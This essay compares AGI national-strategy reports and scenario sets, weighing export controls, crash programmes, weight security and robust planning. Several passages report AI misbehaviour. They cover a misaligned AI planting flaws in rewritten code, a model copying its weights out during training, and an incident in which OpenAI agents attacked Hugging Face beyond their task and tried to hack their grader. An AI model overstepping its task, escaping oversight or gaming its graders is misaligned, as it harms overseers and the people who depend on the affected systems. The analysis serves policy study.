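A coordinating body would bring together intelligence, planning and policy that different agencies now handle separately. Its main drawback is political, because existing agencies would have to give up some authority. If AI turned out to be an ordinary technology that spread slowly, those agencies could probably manage it sector by sector, and the new body would add a layer of bureaucracy. A body with wide powers would also be useful to any government that wanted to abuse AI, and the Federation says its hub should not control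 AI development.

Allies matter because much of the AI supply chain lies outside the United States. The Federation wants the U.S. government to consult them before it takes major action on supply chains or access to technology. Consultation takes time, which would be a drawback if officials had only days to respond to a crisis.

Model weights are worth protecting because a thief would get the product of an expensive training run and could easily strip out the model's safeguards. Fist and colleagues cite RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small, highly secure data centre, and $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. The government could also use such a centre to test models that might try to escape, so it would be useful against both rivals and misaligned models. However, tight security may keep out independent safety researchers.

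Securing model weights matters less if others can soon build an equally good model. Mahmood writes that open-weight models catch up with the frontier in three months on average, while Fist and colleagues say Chinese and open-weight models lag by around eight months. If the shorter figure is right, protecting weights delays others only briefly, and stronger defences become more urgent.

Those defences are the easiest measures to justify if AI stalls, because hackers and epidemics would still be threats. Fist and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year to look for new pathogens in samples from travellers, wastewater and hospitals. They acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, AI had not been shown to help novices significantly with biological weapons, but argue for starting now because defences take time to build. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that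 such defences also help a country compete, because AI's value to it depends on the benefits left after accidents, misuse and disruption.

Even defensive measures can backfire if the AI carrying them out is misaligned. Fist and colleagues suggest having AI rewrite hundreds of millions of lines of insecure code in a safer programming language. A misaligned system could plant flaws in software the whole country depends on. Fist and colleagues also propose an office to look for hidden malicious behaviour in AI systems, and it would be sensible to have it running before the rewriting begins.

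### Steps that would serve six different strategies

Another RAND paper, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025), surveys existing AI strategies, identifies the main difficulties in writing one, and sets out six archetypes, or simplified strategies. It then proposes several no-regret steps as initial foundations for a comprehensive strategy.

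ChatGPT wrote a summary of the paper, Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, which calls for some caution. It gives the aims of the six strategies as:

- keeping the United States ahead in AI technology;
- spreading AI through the domestic economy;
- making the country the hub of the world's AI infrastructure;
- ensuring that AI is safe and aligned at home;
- sharing the benefits among Americans;
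- sharing the benefits with the rest of the world.

A step that served all six aims would be useful even if people disagreed about which aims the country should pursue. But a government could pursue any of these aims whether AI stalled or advanced quickly, so the step might still not be useful if AI progressed unexpectedly. A planner would have to check the step against both the aims and the possible rates of AI progress.

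Few concrete measures serve even the six aims equally well. The ChatGPT summary ends with recommendations for policymakers but doesn't specify which, if any, Mazarr and Agachi consider no-regret. One is a permanent centre for AI strategy, which could plausibly serve every aim. Another is safety institutions with enforcement powers, which would serve the safety strategy but might slow the companies on which technological leadership depends. A third is partnerships on AI infrastructure with allies and emerging nations, which would greatly help American influence abroad but do little directly for workers at home. Of the three, only the strategy centre looks close to no-regret, because it commits the government to very little. In a later RAND newsletter, *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* (February 2026), Mazarr's first recommended step is to build AI expertise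 in the public sector.

### Where the lists disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether the state should build AGI. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants several "moonshot" programmes running in parallel, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to acquire AGI for national security. One would be a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge. The organisation's staff consider this affordable because AGI, unlike the space race, does not depend only on hardware. Oliver Stephenson, who wrote background papers for the Federation's meeting, estimates that such projects could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

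Participants at that meeting also thought that a centralised state effort to build AGI would be infeasible and might backfire, because AI research is largely private, global and open, whereas the wartime project was secret and dominated by the government. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* questions the goal itself, arguing that spreading AI through the economy over the long term matters more than reaching AGI quickly. Like the crash programme in the invented example, moonshots would be worthwhile mainly if AGI were near, controllable and decisive.

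The reports also disagree about how to improve coordination, which almost all of them recommend. The Federation would create a new hub, while Fist and colleagues would make the Commerce Department the lead agency on frontier AI. CNAS would have the White House science office and the National Security Council run a working group together. The Special Competitive Studies Project would have one committee report to the president and a separate team of strategists report to the vice president's office. A government that adopted all of these proposals would have several coordinating bodies and would need another to coordinate them.

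Fist and colleagues also agree with Mahmood that the United States needs technology to verify what other countries are doing with AI. Both would fund much the same research, but they would use the results in very different negotiations. Fist and colleagues hope the technology will make agreements with China possible, and want the two governments to start preparing in their bilateral talks. Mahmood would require foreign adversaries to prove that they are not using AI to threaten American lives.

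### Why the lists agree

These measures may recur because they are useful against different threats. Most help a government find out what is happening or respond faster, whether the danger comes from a rival or from AI itself. Most also cost little compared with the harm they might prevent.

The way such lists are compiled also favours agreement. Stephenson's background papers for the Federation covered many other policies, including export controls, open-source models, legal liability for AI companies and faster adoption. He warned that many of them conflict. Restricting access to advanced models, for example, may prevent misuse but hold back safety research. He added that measures that are essential if AGI is imminent may be unnecessary or even counterproductive if AI develops slowly. The Federation's six options include none of the hard choices he described. If organisers ask 80 people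 for actions that nobody will regret, the participants will tend to leave out whatever they disagree about. The remaining recommendations may be good advice, but participants agree on them partly because of how the question was framed.

Some of the recommendations, such as better coordination and more contact with allies, are also so general that hardly anyone would disagree with them. One way to test the agreement is to add a budget, a responsible agency and a deadline, and see whether it holds. There is little agreement on the details of coordination, since each institute has its own design. The proposals for government testing are closer. The America First Policy Institute has recommended $50 million to $100 million a year for CAISI, and the Institute for Progress proposed $84 million for the same centre. The agreement on testing is still incomplete, because Mahmood leaves open which agencies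 should lead it.

The authors may also think alike. RAND experts took part in the Federation's meeting, and Stephenson's papers draw on RAND's account of the security problems that AGI might pose. Fist and colleagues cite the America First Policy Institute's budget figure and RAND's cost estimates and security guidelines. All four lists come from American institutes, and three of them treat American leadership in AI as a goal. In the Atlantic Council's *US Leadership in the Age of AI* (2026), a commission likewise reports finding "cohesion, consensus, and shared purpose", but this is less impressive given that its task was to work out how the United States could sustain its lead. Policy institutes may also be inclined to recommend things they supply themselves, such as war games and expert analysis.

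These recommendations recur for different reasons. The case for government testing is fairly specific, and authors with different priorities support it. Reports that recommend coordination mostly share the word but mean different things by it. Shared assumptions probably explain much of the support for export controls, which are in the three lists that aim for American leadership but not in the Federation's.

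### What opponents agree on

Agreement is better evidence when it comes from people who expect different futures. The best example is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, much as electricity did. Three of their co-authors on the joint statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates dramatically. At the time of the joint statement, these three had median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for AI that can do virtually everything people can do. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to keep outperforming the best AI systems in many jobs for at least 50 years.

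At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who attended, wrote a first draft of the statement, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

All of them want governments to build the technical expertise to follow AI and help evaluate models. They also want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to check the systems, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. These proposals match two of the recurring measures, government testing and information from developers. Kapoor and colleagues go further than most of the lists by saying that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also agree that improving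 AI rapidly in secret would be dangerous, which is an argument against any secret government moonshot.

This agreement is stronger support than another institute's list would be, but the two camps agree on policy for a period in which they also largely agree on the facts. All of them thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what to do if it arrives in 2027. They also expected AI to remain mostly a tool until 2029, unable to operate autonomously for long periods. That already looks doubtful, because Fist and colleagues describe a recent incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model autonomously attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

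The joint statement is also little evidence that people whose main concern is rivalry with China would support these measures, because neither camp argues mainly from that concern. Mahmood provides some of that evidence for government testing, since he puts American dominance first and also wants independent tests. His support and the joint statement make testing the best supported of the recurring measures, although the Special Competitive Studies Project, the institute most focused on beating China, does not recommend it.

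Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for agreement at a much more general level. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their lives, and an international security order stable enough to let that develop. Opponents could accept both points and still disagree about every policy in the table. Their paper is also weaker evidence of agreement than the joint statement, because RAND researchers wrote it to bridge the camps, whereas the joint statement came from the opponents themselves.

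Even the signatories disagree about how to control more powerful systems. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think solving alignment is extremely important for such systems because they expect other means of control to fail. Kapoor and Narayanan trust those other means more. Their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explains why a "middle ground" between the two views is hard to find. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has since published its own programme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the programme's central element is a joint AI regulatory regime, which is far more ambitious than anything in the joint statement.

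## Whether the advice changes from one scenario to another

The measures that recur in most reports may be good ideas in any future. It is also possible that their authors would have recommended them whatever scenarios they had written. Four scenario sets from 2025 and 2026 help to tell these explanations apart: an essay in the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, RAND's eight AGI futures, the Ottawa workshop report, and the work of the Centre for Future Generations. A reader can apply three checks to each:

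- Would the advice change if the authors removed a scenario?
- Could they have written the same list without any scenarios?
- Did they reject any option because it failed in one of the scenarios?

If the scenarios shaped the advice, removing one should usually change something, and at least a few options should have failed.

### Eight worlds from three questions

The advice changes most in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 and later on the website Kritik Bakis. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, wrote it with Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers.

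- Will AI reach superintelligence, meaning that it far outpaces humans and can improve itself? The alternative is "bounded and jagged" intelligence, which is superb at tasks such as coding, weaker at others such as judgment, and runs into limits for at least a while.
- After a breakthrough, will rivals find it easy or hard to catch up? They might copy it through espionage, stolen model weights or distillation, which means training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one. Catching up would be hard if the frontier depended on special hardware, data and expertise.
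- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using existing AI and waiting to copy American advances?

The answers combine into eight worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman describe what the United States might do in each. The table shows what they recommend or expect on six measures. A dash means they do not discuss the measure in that world.

| World | Export controls | Crash programme | Protecting model weights | Open release | Spreading US systems abroad | Restraint agreed with China |
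|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence, catching up hard, China racing | Tighten to the limit | Consider one | Harden against theft and sabotage | – | – | Plausible but fragile |
| 2. Superintelligence, catching up hard, China not racing | – | Probably unnecessary | Protect | – | Selective, for allies and partners | US could slow down alone |
| 3. Superintelligence, catching up easy, China racing | Buy time at best | High research spending, no national champion | – | – | Main contest if China has its own chips | Hard to enforce, but more viable |
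| 4. Superintelligence, catching up easy, China not racing | – | Stronger case for holding back | – | – | Move before China does | – |
| 5. Bounded AI, catching up hard, China racing | Useful if they don't hinder deployment abroad | No emergency spending | Still matters | – | Fast and wide | – |
| 6. Bounded AI, catching up hard, China not racing | – | – | Keep critical elements at home | – | Selective, with safety first | – |
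| 7. Bounded AI, catching up easy, China racing | Less useful, may backfire | Keep pace with China | Secrecy brings little | Consider for safe versions | Core of foreign policy | – |
| 8. Bounded AI, catching up easy, China not racing | – | Weaker case for public spending | – | Likely to dominate | Make them the global default | – |

The advice on export controls reverses. In World One, the US government would tighten them as far as it could enforce them. In World Seven, the controls would bring less benefit, and in extreme cases they might hold back the spread of American systems while China got around the controls by copying the technology.

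World One and World Seven differ in both how easily China can catch up and the limit on AI progress, but the table also shows what happens when only one of these changes. If only the ease of catching up changes, from World One to World Three, export controls go from a central policy to a way of buying time, and they become almost useless if China develops its own chips. If only the limit on AI progress changes, from World One to World Five, export controls remain valuable. So for an official deciding on export controls, it is more important to know how easily China can catch up than whether superintelligence is coming.

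This matters for the lists from American institutes, because three of the four call for tighter controls. Mahmood, who wrote one of them, also thinks that open-weight models catch up within months, which sounds like a scenario where copying is easy. He could still be right about controls, which Sullivan and Feldman think would gain some time if the copying relied on theft or distillation. But then the case for tighter controls depends on how the copying happens, which makes them a poor candidate for a no-regret action.

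The case for a crash programme is clear in only one of the eight worlds. In World One, where superintelligence is in reach, catching up is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman say Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, military-style secrecy and perhaps wider use of a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. If China is not racing, they think this mobilisation is probably unnecessary, even with superintelligence in reach. If catching up is easy, a single national champion adds little security because rivals would soon have whatever it built. The Special Competitive Studies Project's proposal for several state-funded AGI "moonshots" therefore depends on all three of World One's conditions.

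Open release is mainly an idea for World Seven, where secrecy would achieve little. The United States might do better there to publish or widely license safe versions of its models, so that other countries run them on American or allied platforms. In World Two, the government would instead try to prevent uncontrolled proliferation.

Sullivan and Feldman discuss an agreement with China only in worlds where superintelligence is possible. They consider it fragile in World One, where each side could gain a great deal by cheating. They consider it more viable in World Three, because both governments would fear that rogue states and terrorists might soon have the same technology.

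Twenty of the 48 cells are empty, and some of the gaps matter. For example, Sullivan and Feldman discuss export controls only in the four worlds where China is racing, but they warn that in World Two China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. Officials in that world would want to know whether to keep the controls in the meantime.

As Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge, American policy partly determines which world comes about, since tighter export controls make catching up harder. An official who drops the controls because China seems to be catching up easily may therefore help make catching up easy. The axes also leave out whether people can control a superintelligence. Sullivan and Feldman treat loss of control as a risk to manage in several worlds, and suggest adding a choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence if it becomes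 clear that superintelligence is within reach. A crash programme would probably look worse if they had already added it.

### A base case and a hedge

According to Sullivan and Feldman, some priorities hold across most of the eight worlds, although each matters more in some worlds than in others. The United States needs computing power and the energy to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, and talented people. It also needs to manage the risks of AI, spread its AI systems abroad, and work with allies.

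These headings are broad, and the policies under them can differ. Spreading American systems abroad is a priority in nearly every world, but the aim varies. In World Six it is to ensure that those systems are safe and fit democratic values, while in World Five it is to get capable systems into wide use before Chinese alternatives take hold. An official told only that "diffusion" is robust would not know whether to subsidise exports or screen them.

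Sullivan and Feldman propose choosing specific policies in three steps. Officials first pick a base case, the world they think most likely, and ask whether each major proposal makes sense there. They then look at the worlds where the country is most exposed, such as World One, even if they think those worlds unlikely, and ask what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes. Finally, they adjust the strategy by sorting policies into those that work in several worlds, those they could reverse later, and those that would do damage if the base case is wrong.

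Suppose officials consider World Seven most likely. Publishing the weights of safe models looks sensible there because rivals would soon copy them anyway. But nobody can recall published weights, and they might help China in World One, where it is racing at the frontier. Giving foreign customers access to models that run on American servers is easier to reverse, so officials could start with that and keep the option of publishing the weights later. They might also pay to secure the leading companies' data centres. This is a hedge in the usual sense, since the spending would be largely wasted in World Seven but very important in World One.

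Unlike minimax regret, this rule requires a judgement about likelihood, though only a rough one. Sullivan and Feldman do not name a base case or give probabilities. They want the government to prepare a plan for each of the eight worlds, and they want intelligence agencies to track which one is approaching. Their essay shows that advice can depend on the scenario, but it leaves the choice of policy to officials.

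### Three other sets

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) examine who would gain from AGI. They drafted scenarios from existing research and statements by people in the industry, then tested and revised them in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers. The eight final scenarios combine two kinds of AGI development, centralised and decentralised, with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, AGI strengthens its adversaries, AGI weakens both, or AGI development halts. For example, centralised development strengthens the United States in "The New '90s", and decentralised development strengthens its adversaries in "Cold War 2".

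The RAND team says its scenarios are meant to broaden policymakers' thinking and give them concrete futures to prepare for, and its summary recommends no particular policy. The scenarios would also be hard to use for testing policies, because one of the axes is the outcome, so each scenario already fixes how well the United States has done. For example, "Authoritarian Advantage" assumes that China has come out ahead, which makes it a poor test of how well export controls work. Lempert and colleagues avoid this problem in robust decision making by separating the uncertain factors from the measures of success. RAND's scenarios are better suited to working backwards from each outcome to the decisions that could have led to it.

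The Ottawa report does link recommendations to particular scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota sort their proposals into 11 "no regrets" responses, which are likely to be useful in "all or multiple scenarios", and "necessary bets", which would help prevent the worst outcome of a specific scenario. This definition of "no regrets" is even looser than usual, since an action useful in only two of the five scenarios could qualify.

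The bets differ widely between scenarios. If AI stalls, governments should remove regulatory obstacles to its adoption. If progress is rapid but stops just short of AGI, they may need joint international limits on how far societies automate. If two or more actors control superintelligences, rival powers should agree on predictable forms of sabotage and retaliation so that a crisis does not escalate suddenly. The proposals also include antitrust measures for a single controlled superintelligence, and emergency shutdown mechanisms, stockpiles and citizen defence brigades for an uncontrollable one.

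Cass-Beggs and da Mota then largely abandon the distinction. They say the conventional approach is to carry out the no-regrets actions and only keep the bets ready, but argue that governments may have to implement both as soon as possible because the stakes are so high and capabilities could jump suddenly. They call the cost of acting now "relatively modest" compared with the risks and benefits, but don't estimate it. If a government follows this advice, sorting actions into the two groups makes little difference to what it does this year. The bets also conflict, since a country cannot easily remove obstacles to AI adoption while negotiating limits on the overall level of adoption. Officials would need the scenarios to decide which to do first.

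The Centre for Future Generations published its five scenarios in July 2025, also in the form of a paper, *Advanced AI*, by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025). Besides the plateau, they are:

- Big AI, in which a few companies dominate;
- Arms Race, between the United States and China;
- Diplomacy, in which a serious incident leads governments to cooperate;
- Takeoff, in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

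The original report opens with five general takeaways, none of which is advice for a particular scenario. Two of them are that AI may centralise power and that open models require strong defences against misuse. The Centre itself later tested policies against the scenarios in *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues. The paper came out at the start of April 2026, according to the Centre's report to a funder in Manifund's *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*.

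The team began with more than 40 policy options for Europe. Evaluators judged how urgent, politically feasible and difficult each option was, and how well it held up across the five scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. The Centre for Future Generations kept 20, including a unified European capital market, AI experts in government at close to industry pay, AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure, and a "CERN for AI" (a jointly governed laboratory with enough computing power to train frontier models). Of the four sets, only this one was used to test a long list of policies against every scenario and drop some.

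### Removing and adding scenarios

Removing a scenario changes the specific advice in two of the sets. Without World One, Sullivan and Feldman would have no reason to discuss a new Manhattan Project. Without World Seven, they would lose their case for open release and most of their warning that export controls can backfire. Their broad priorities would still hold if any single world were removed.

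If Cass-Beggs and da Mota dropped the uncontrollable superintelligence scenario, the citizen defence brigades would have little purpose. The case for being able to stop the development of superintelligence would be weaker but would not disappear, because they also want a way to pause development when progress is rapid but just short of AGI. The effect on the 11 no-regrets responses is harder to tell, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota do not say which scenarios each one serves. A response that is useful in only two scenarios would lose its no-regrets label if one of them were dropped.

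The check works differently for the European list, because an option that does well in all five scenarios also does well in any four. Removing a scenario therefore can't take an option off the list. It can only add options that failed in the removed scenario. The same is true of any list meant to be robust, so adding a scenario and seeing which options drop out is a more demanding test.

The Centre for Future Generations has published how it chose its scenarios, so readers can see which ones it left out. The team described the future with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. These questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and later revised the stories with help from outside experts.

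One of the discarded combinations is an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research. The Centre for Future Generations considered it unrealistic because AI would probably not become a top security priority unless it was accelerating its own development. But the combination closely resembles World Seven, where AI progress is bounded, China races anyway, and Sullivan and Feldman's advice on export controls reverses. One of the 20 European options is to strengthen Europe's leverage in the semiconductor supply chain. That leverage would probably be worth less if China could copy advances easily, so World Seven would be a good scenario to add.

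The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It said such futures were not unlikely, but left them out because misuse matters more for policy. This is a reasonable way to choose scenarios that will make officials think, but it biases a test of policies, because no scenario shows open release of the most powerful models turning out well.

The advice can differ even between two endings of the same scenario. In one ending of the Centre for Future Generations' plateau scenario, open-source models keep prices low and make useful tools widely available. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful open model in December 2027, and ransomware attacks overwhelm shops, logistics networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained above a certain scale.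 The advice on open release depends on how capable the released model is and whether its safeguards hold, which a planner would miss by testing the policy against the plateau scenario as a whole.

### Whether the lists needed the scenarios

Someone who had never seen the scenarios could have given much of the robust advice. Sullivan and Feldman present their lasting priorities before they describe any of the eight worlds, though they may have settled on those priorities after working through the scenarios.

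Some of the European options predate the test. The Centre for Future Generations says it used the scenarios both to identify options and to test them, but that its longlist also drew on its earlier research. The first item on its final list, a unified capital market, is an old proposal. The Centre says that weak venture funding and fragmented capital markets are not new problems, and that Mario Draghi's and Enrico Letta's reports on Europe's economy documented them exhaustively.

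The scenarios can still affect how urgent a familiar proposal is. The Centre for Future Generations considers the capital market critical in Big AI and Arms Race, where a country's position depends on how much capital it can concentrate, and less urgent in a plateau. In Takeoff, Europe would need to have the capacity already, because progress would be too fast to build it once it was needed. This is a good reason to act early, though the Draghi report made the same recommendation without it.

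The best example of advice that came out of the scenarios is in the Ottawa report. As a no-regrets response, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend keeping redundant physical and digital stores of knowledge in case the internet shuts down, whether by accident or because governments have to contain a rogue AI. Few security officials would have thought of this if they had started from ordinary AI policy. Participants proposed archives of some kind when discussing three different futures: rapid progress short of AGI, a single superintelligence under American control, and an uncontrollable one. Their reasons ranged from the loss of human expertise to the collapse of society. This is more impressive than agreement on a general aim, because the proposal is concrete and people arrived at it for different reasons.

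One participant compared such preparations to wheelchair ramps, which the law requires for wheelchair users but which also help anyone with a pram or a delivery. The comparison fits archives well, since they would also be useful after a war or a large cyberattack, but it fits citizen defence brigades less well.

### Which options failed

RAND's scenarios do not include a set of policies that could fail. Cass-Beggs and da Mota never reject a proposal for being harmful in another scenario, and they suggest implementing proposals that work against each other. Sullivan and Feldman identify scenarios in which export controls, secrecy and a national champion would achieve little, but they do not rule out any policy.

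In the remaining test, the European one, at least half of the options dropped out, but it is difficult to say how many failed because of a scenario. The Centre for Future Generations gave extra weight to options with high confidence and many top-ten votes, and says that it preferred robust, feasible measures to those that were politically challenging or useful only in particular scenarios. An option could therefore miss the list because evaluators thought it was too politically difficult. If three or more evaluators saw a significant downside in specific scenarios, the team flagged the option as potentially controversial but did not automatically exclude it. The introduction, which explains this method, does not name the options that failed.

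The CERN for AI shows why the names would help. In one ending of the Centre's own plateau scenario, the fictional FrontierAI's huge training run brings little improvement. A publicly funded laboratory with frontier-scale computing could make the same expensive mistake. It might still be worthwhile for its safety research and the partnerships it would support. But a strict test could have rejected it, so knowing what the evaluators thought of it in a plateau would help a lot in judging how strict the test was.

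The Centre for Future Generations also warns against picking individual measures from the list, because leaving some out can undermine the rest. The CERN for AI, for example, would need the computing infrastructure that another recommendation is meant to provide. If so, the robustness of the whole package matters more than that of any single measure, and a package of 20 reforms can fail if governments adopt only some of them.

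Supporters of these reports can reasonably reply that the aim of robust planning is to find actions that work in many futures, so the advice need not change from one scenario to the next. If better cyber defences help in a plateau, an arms race and a takeoff, the method has found such an action.

The reply is correct, but agreement across scenarios counts as evidence only if the options could have failed. Robust decision making uses a computer to search for failures, whereas with written scenarios someone has to look for them deliberately. It would help to include a few options that have serious supporters but should fail in at least one scenario, such as a crash programme or the open release of frontier models, and to publish where each one fails. If those options failed the test and government evaluators passed it, the case for evaluators would be stronger.

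Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds suggest that planners can check whether advice changes between scenarios without a computer model. Once Sullivan and Feldman asked about export controls instead of "competitiveness", the answers quickly began to differ from one world to another. Vague options pass nearly every test because readers can imagine a version that suits each scenario.

An option that passed in several sets of scenarios would also deserve more confidence, because the sets have different gaps. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and transformative, so they have no scenario in which AI progress plateaus. Sullivan and Feldman do not vary how controllable AI is. The European set has no scenario with an arms race but no automated research. Stronger cyber defence does well by this standard, since it is on both the Canadian and European lists, and Sullivan and Feldman recommend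 it when superintelligence is easy to copy. A planner would still have to consider what happens if the defending AI is misaligned.

However, the sets are not independent. The Centre for Future Generations credits Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Jeff Alstott of RAND with advising on the European scenarios, and Pavel and colleagues thank Alstott for supporting their report.

### Other uses of scenarios

Scenarios can be worth writing even if they never change a list of recommendations, because planners tend to neglect futures that look strange. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who saw "a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". The RAND team chose high-impact futures over likely ones, and warns that interviewing mainly AI experts may have led it to give technical factors too much weight.

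Governments also use scenarios to examine existing policies. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* reports that departments have used the office's earlier scenarios to stress-test policies. The office has since worked with the AI Security Institute on an updated set. Existing policies suit this kind of test better than a list of new ideas, because they are specific and somebody is responsible for them.

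Scenarios can reveal the assumptions behind a policy disagreement. Someone who wants all available money to go into frontier research usually assumes that breakthroughs will compound and be hard to copy, while someone who would rather spread American systems abroad often assumes the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that each side place its argument in the grid of eight worlds, because the two may agree about what to do in a given world and disagree only about which world they are in. Evidence about how quickly Chinese companies reproduce American models could then settle part of the argument, whereas more debate about export controls probably would not.

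Scenarios can also expose an assumption that all the participants share. In Ottawa, participants discussed one future in which only the United States controls a superintelligence and another in which only China does. Some called Chinese control the worst thing that could possibly happen. Several thought American control less dangerous because the United States is Canada's ally and its values would limit the risk. Then someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance. The only answer Cass-Beggs and da Mota report is that Canada should hope to be on the Americans' good side when they develop superintelligence.

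## Measures that help against a rival but harm if AI is misaligned

The most serious conflict for AGI planners is that a policy that helps against a rival can do damage if AI is misaligned. The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes how the same system might give its designer enormous power or escape human control entirely. A government that rushes to build such a system has less time to make sure it can be controlled.

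### Five hard problems

The list of national-security problems that Mitre presented to the Senate covers both dangers:

- wonder weapons, meaning a sudden breakthrough that gives the first country to reach AGI a decisive military advantage;
- systemic shifts, in which AGI changes the balance of power more broadly, for example by making it easier to find an enemy's forces than to hide one's own;
- empowered nonexperts, who could use AGI as a "malicious mentor" while developing dangerous weapons;
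- artificial entities, meaning AI systems that act on their own and possibly against their developers' intentions;
- instability, because governments racing towards AGI might misjudge each other's progress and attack first.

Mitre has stressed that progress on one of these five problems could unintentionally make another worse. He suggested using them to judge whether the Pentagon's National Defense Strategy deals properly with AGI, and he told RAND that a sensible strategy should not "over-optimize" for any of them. In his example, a crash programme to address the problem of wonder weapons provokes China, which makes instability worse. The list helps officials notice such conflicts but not decide which problem to put first.

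### Four measures against a rival

A centralised crash programme is the most ambitious of the measures aimed at a rival. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged the government to start one modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, writes that the Defense Production Act of 1950 might let the president reserve the necessary computing power for a single project, though it is unclear whether the law extends that far. A state project might also protect its models better from theft. She cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined foreign governments from stealing model weights.

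If AI is hard to control, a national project founded to beat a rival may take too many risks. Miles Brundage, in his essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences could become catastrophic as the technology improves. His evidence comes from companies, and a national project would end the race among American ones, so in principle it could be slower and more careful than they were. That would depend on its orders, and an order to beat China would probably leave little room for caution.

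Secrecy protects AI projects from spies and attackers. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, lists concealing AGI facilities as one way to make a rival doubt that an attack would succeed. But secrecy also leaves fewer people who might notice a model misbehaving. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that technical staff will see the signs first, and that a powerful model could do serious harm before its release, for example by copying its weights to outside computers during training. In a closed project, the staff could warn only their superiors.

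Secrecy has drawbacks even in a rivalry. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the period before AGI is the most dangerous, when states must guess at each other's capabilities and may be wrong. She thinks a fast but transparent race could be more stable than a slow and opaque one. Mueller also lists transparency as a way to reassure a nervous rival, but a government can't be transparent about a facility whose existence it is trying to hide.

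The third measure is to get AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies quickly. Mitre cites research on the history of military innovation suggesting that adopting a new technology matters more than inventing it first. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, wants the US military to respond by becoming "twice as lethal at half the cost". In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025), he called for work that used to take years to be done in months, and work that took months to be done in days.

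A misaligned system would do more damage inside a military network than as a chatbot. The best evidence that this could happen is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents attacked targets they had not been asked to attack and that were unrelated to their task, and that they tried to hack the software that graded them. A cyber command that gave similar agents access to live networks would take the same risk with more dangerous tools.

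Armed forces can adopt AI without handing authority to it, though. Mitre makes the fairly modest recommendation that cyber operators experiment with the best models and learn their limits. That would help in a rivalry and also teach the armed forces how such systems go wrong. The danger grows when commanders let AI act without human approval because waiting for it takes too long.

Export controls on advanced chips are the hardest of the four to judge, because their supporters also defend them as a safety measure. Anthropic argues that computing power is the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China with tighter controls and less copying of American models. If the two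 sides were level, companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments would hesitate to regulate, but a comfortable lead would ease both problems.

Anthropic competes with the companies that the controls hold back, so the argument suits its interests. Part of its evidence is a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. That result is a good reason to worry about criminals using DeepSeek, but it provides little evidence about whether either country's models would obey their own developers.

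The controls may also work too slowly. According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, China has enough chips to match the scale of leading American training runs, which used about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up with clusters several times larger. The chip shortage would constrain China more by 2030, when a single frontier model might need millions. The controls would therefore help most to preserve a lead if AGI came late.

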